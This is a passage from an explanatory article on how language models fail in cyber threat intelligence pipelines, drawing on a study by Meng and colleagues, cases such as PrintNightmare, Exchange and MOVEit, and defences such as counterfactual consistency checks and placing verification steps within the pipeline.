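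The models also did each task separately, with inputs supplied by the test. The scores therefore estimate, at best, how accurate a model is when the previous stage's result is right, and don't measure how accurate it is when that result is wrong. Suppose GPT-5 links an incident to a CVE with an accuracy of 0.65, then uses the result to choose the actor, with an accuracy of 0.89 if the CVE is right. The final accuracy could be as low as 0.58 if a wrong CVE always led to the wrong actor, or as high as 0.89 if a wrong CVE made no difference.

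### How the team labelled failures

Many of the tasks have no single correct answer, so Meng and colleagues first decided what counted as a failure. They measured how similar each answer was to a reference text, grouped the answers by score and read a few from each group. They used these to set score cutoffs for success and failure, applied the cutoffs to the remaining answers and checked borderline cases by hand. People had to read less than 1.5% of the cases.

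The team then wrote a list of failure types based on a sample of failures. A language model sorted further failures into these types, and people read those that didn't fit and added new types until they found no more types to add. GPT-5, Llama 4, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 labelled each failure twice, the second time after seeing one another's labels. People decided the cases where the models disagreed or changed their answers.

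The failures fall into 15 types, grouped into three classes. Each rate is a share of all test cases, and one case can belong to several classes.

| Class | What goes wrong | General models | Security-trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | The model treats things that appear together as connected | 20.4% | 11.6% |
| Contradictory knowledge | Sources conflict or go out of date | 35.9% | 26.4% |
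| Constrained generalisation | The model forces an unfamiliar attack into a familiar pattern | 33.7% | 31.1% |

Conflicting reports were the most common single problem for general models, at 25.4%, and contradictions between old and new evidence affected 17.5%. Security-trained models had the most trouble with new kinds of attack, at 28.3%.

The study gives a rate of 17.7% for one type of spurious correlation in security-trained models, but 11.6% for the whole class. At least one of these figures must be wrong, because a type can't be more common than the class that contains it.

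The labels are also less certain than a reader might assume from percentages given to two decimal places. The labelling method used each label about as often as human annotators did, for example 22.33% against 22.29% for conflicting reports, but this doesn't show that they gave the same labels to the same cases. Three of the four labelling models were also among the models under test, so some of the mistakes they labelled were their own.

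### PrintNightmare, Exchange and MOVEit

Microsoft's monthly security bulletins often list many flaws in one product. In one case, GPT-5 processed such a bulletin along with a threat report that cited CVE-2021-34527, a Windows printing flaw known as PrintNightmare. It wrongly concluded that attackers had exploited all the listed flaws in the same campaign. Each CVE number was real, so a program that checks identifiers would have accepted them all. An attribution model might then search for a group that uses the whole set, and a hospital might patch a dozen unexploited flaws before an exploited one.

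The second case concerns the 2021 attacks on Microsoft Exchange mail servers, which Microsoft blamed on a group it called Hafnium. Some advisories said that the patches fully dealt with the threat. Others warned that web shells, small programs through which attackers control a server, could remain after patching. A system using Qwen relied on the first set and wrongly treated the threat as resolved. The advisories disagreed partly because fixing the vulnerability is a separate task from removing an intruder who is already inside, and a patch does only the first. A hospital that assumed patching had made it safe could close the incident while the attackers were still reading its email.

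MOVEit, a file-transfer program, is the most complicated case. In 2023, attackers used a flaw in it, CVE-2023-34362, to steal data from a large number of organisations. Meng and colleagues describe three errors:

1. **Context.** Triage treated the attack as ordinary exploitation of Microsoft's web server software and missed the specific flaw in MOVEit.
2. **Attribution.** The attack was put down to a group called Silence because of a link to Truebot, a program that downloads other malware. Later evidence pointed to the criminal group Cl0p.
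3. **Prediction.** The forecast assumed a typical ransomware attack on one victim. It missed the effect on organisations such as the BBC, whose payroll provider, Zellis, used MOVEit.

The first error could well have caused the third, because an analyst who doesn't know that the flaw is in MOVEit has no reason to ask who uses MOVEit. The second could also have contributed to the third, since Cl0p had already stolen data from many organisations at once through other file-transfer products. But the second error may have had its own cause, because the link to Truebot could have misled an analyst who had identified the flaw correctly. It is also unclear how many of the mistakes a language model made, because the description begins with "early CTI reporting".

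Some failures in later stages do not come from earlier errors. In one case, a model recommended that a company upgrade Log4j to fix the Log4Shell flaw, which was sound general advice. The upgrade conflicted with the company's own logging software and crashed applications, so the company postponed it.

Meng and colleagues argue that early mistakes carry forward as "facts" that later stages can hardly disprove. The cases make this plausible, but the study doesn't measure how often it happens. To measure that, the team would have had to correct the context in a sample of failures, run attribution again and count how many answers became right.

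### Does the answer survive an edit?

The study also proposes a way to catch doubtful answers before they reach the next stage. The counterfactual consistency check edits details that supposedly shouldn't affect the answer, such as the report's date or the victim's industry, and asks the model again. The score is:

Ω(y | x) = (1/n) × Σ 1[answer to xₖ = y]

Here x is the original input, y is the model's answer to it, and x₁ to xₙ are the edited inputs. The bracket is 1 if the answer stays the same and 0 if it changes, so Ω is the share of edits that do not change the answer.

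Suppose a model attributes the HeronLoader attack to Salt Harrier. A SOC makes five copies of the report and changes a different detail in each: the date, the country, the victim's sector, the victim's size and the publisher. The model still names Salt Harrier for three of the five copies, so the score is 0.6. If the SOC requires at least 0.8, it flags the answer instead of passing it on. The method can also produce a new answer by combining the model's probabilities across the edited copies, giving less weight to copies where the model's confidence is low.

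A model that gives the same wrong answer every time passes this check. Changing the date on the PrintNightmare bulletin would leave all its CVEs in place, so GPT-5 could draw the same false conclusion from every copy. The Olympic Destroyer malware would be a worse case. Its forged header matched Lazarus, and changing the report's date or the victim's industry would not affect that match, so a model fooled by the header could score a perfect 1.

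The edited details can also be real evidence. Addresses change hands, for example, so a good model should sometimes change its answer when the date changes, which the check would mark as instability. Meng and colleagues treat dates as incidental here, but elsewhere in the study they recommend ranking recent evidence above old evidence. A SOC would need a different list of safe edits for each question, because the date may matter a great deal to who controls an address but little to what a piece of malware does.

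Even so, the check raised the scores of all 15 models on all 28 tasks, by between 0.012 and 0.125. GPT-5's F1 for spotting false flags rose from 0.68 to 0.77, and Mixtral's from 0.46 to 0.57. GPT-5 gained much less at predicting exploitation, where its AUC rose from 0.82 to 0.84. None of the 420 scores fell, which is a little surprising because some edits should remove useful evidence. The comparison was with ordinary single answers, so part of the gain may come from combining several answers, which could help even without edits.

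### Better retrieval and stricter reasoning

Meng and colleagues tested a second set of defences separately. Some change what the model reads by adding dates to the evidence, ranking recent reports higher, removing near-copies and grouping reports that agree with one another. Others set rules for how the model reasons. It must quote a passage for each connection it claims, and it may not connect two things only because they appear on the same page. It can also answer that the evidence is insufficient.

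The table shows how often five types of failure occurred in general models.

| Failure | No defence | Retrieval only | Reasoning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old and new evidence conflict | 17.5% | 4.3% | 10.5% | 2.6% |
| Reports conflict | 25.4% | 6.8% | 14.6% | 4.2% |
| The model connects things only mentioned together | 4.6% | 3.1% | 1.9% | 1.1% |
| The model mistakes a shared background factor for a cause | 13.6% | 10.5% | 5.7% | 3.1% |
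| The attack is of a new kind | 22.3% | 19.6% | 11.5% | 7.9% |

Retrieval helped most when the model's evidence was old or conflicting, as in the Exchange case. Reasoning rules helped more when the evidence was adequate but the model drew conclusions it didn't support, as with PrintNightmare. Both helped less with new attacks, for which there may be little to retrieve.

The improvements are probably smaller in practice, because the team wrote the rules after studying these failures and reports the new rates for the same dataset. A model can also avoid most of the listed kinds of failure by answering "insufficient evidence", which leaves the work to an analyst. The study would be more useful to a SOC if it reported how often the models declined to answer.

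### When a mistake comes back as a source

An error can also return to the start of the process through a feedback loop. Suppose a hospital's model wrongly attributes HeronLoader to Grey Lantern, and the hospital shares the report with its sector's exchange group. Another hospital's model finds the report and repeats the attribution in its own. A month later, the first hospital's model searches for HeronLoader, finds the second report and becomes more confident in its original answer.

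In one form of circular reporting, a hospital's own mistake comes back to it looking like outside confirmation. Language models speed up this loop because they can read and write reports within minutes.

A simple calculation shows when the loop grows. If each report containing the error leads to m new reports that repeat it, and checks stop a share c of those, then each report produces on average:

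new copies = m × (1 − c)

If nobody checked, an error in one threat report would be repeated in an average of m later reports. If m is 3 and checks stop half of the repeats, each report with the error leads to 1.5 more, and the error spreads until somebody corrects it publicly. If checks stop 80%, each leads to only 0.6 more, and the error dies out after an average of 2.5 reports, including the original. The threshold between these two outcomes is stopping two thirds of the repeats. Nobody has measured m for threat reports, but it is presumably higher for reports on a famous group than for reports on an obscure one.

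Feedback loops can also form inside one organisation. A SOC may store its agents' conclusions for use in later cases, or train a classifier on alerts its analysts have accepted. Fake warnings badly damaged such a classifier in the retraining experiment by Shafee and colleagues. Singh and Pawar recommend checking a claim before an agent writes it to permanent memory, because every agent that later reads the memory will inherit any error in it. *The Evolution of Agentic AI in Cybersecurity* (2025) warns that a mistake can spread quickly through a multi-agent system once a second agent has approved it.

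A feedback loop can also spread corrections. Microsoft's Threat Research Agent incorporates experts' corrections into the prompts for later reports, so one correction can prevent the same mistake many times. However, a wrong correction could affect every later report.

### Where to put the checks

It seems obvious that a check should come as early as possible, but the model of the chain shows that this isn't always so. Take the four stages without recovery, whose final accuracy was 0.66, and add one check that finds and corrects 60% of errors without spoiling any correct output:

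after the first stage: (0.90 + 0.6 × 0.10) × 0.9³ ≈ 0.70

after the last stage: 0.656 + 0.6 × 0.344 ≈ 0.86

The later check does better because it can also catch errors from the second, third and fourth stages. An early check does better only if errors are much easier to find early. If the final check caught 10% of errors, roughly the share caught by Singh and Pawar's last check, accuracy would be 0.69, slightly below the result with the early check. A SOC therefore has good reason to check at both points. It can check hashes and CVE numbers while they are still in a list, and give the final reviewer the original report as well as the finished text.

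The table sets out suitable checks for the main cases in this section.

| Case | Where the check belongs | What to check | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| The PDF reader's hash | Between extraction and rule writing | Whether the hash belongs to a known genuine program | The hash of a genuine program that few people use |
| PrintNightmare | Between contextualisation and attribution | Whether a passage says that attackers exploited each CVE in this campaign | A false claim made outright in the source |
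| Exchange | Between patching and closing the incident | Whether web shells remain on the server | A web shell that the search doesn't recognise |
| MOVEit: missed flaw | Between contextualisation and attribution | Which program on the server the attackers exploited | A flaw that leaves no clear trace in the logs |
| MOVEit: wrong group | Between attribution and prediction | Who else uses Truebot, and what the forecast would be for each suspect | A group that nobody has yet linked to the tool |
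| MOVEit: narrow forecast | Before the forecast goes out | Which suppliers use the program and whose data they hold | A supplier missing from the organisation's records |
| Feedback loop | Before a claim enters the database | Whether the supporting report draws on the SOC's own | A reworded copy that names no source |

Software can do the first check with very little extra work. Most of the other checks need a person or a second model with access to the original evidence, and a person checking at each handover is as short of time as one checking at the end.

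Strict checks can also remove true claims, which lowers a. Suppose a SOC accepted a claim of exploitation only if the CVE was in CISA's KEV catalogue. This rule would remove many of the false links in the PrintNightmare case, but it would also reject the first accurate report of a newly exploited flaw, when the hospital has most to gain from patching. A check could instead label such a claim "unconfirmed" and pass it on with its source, so the next stage can use it without treating it as fact.
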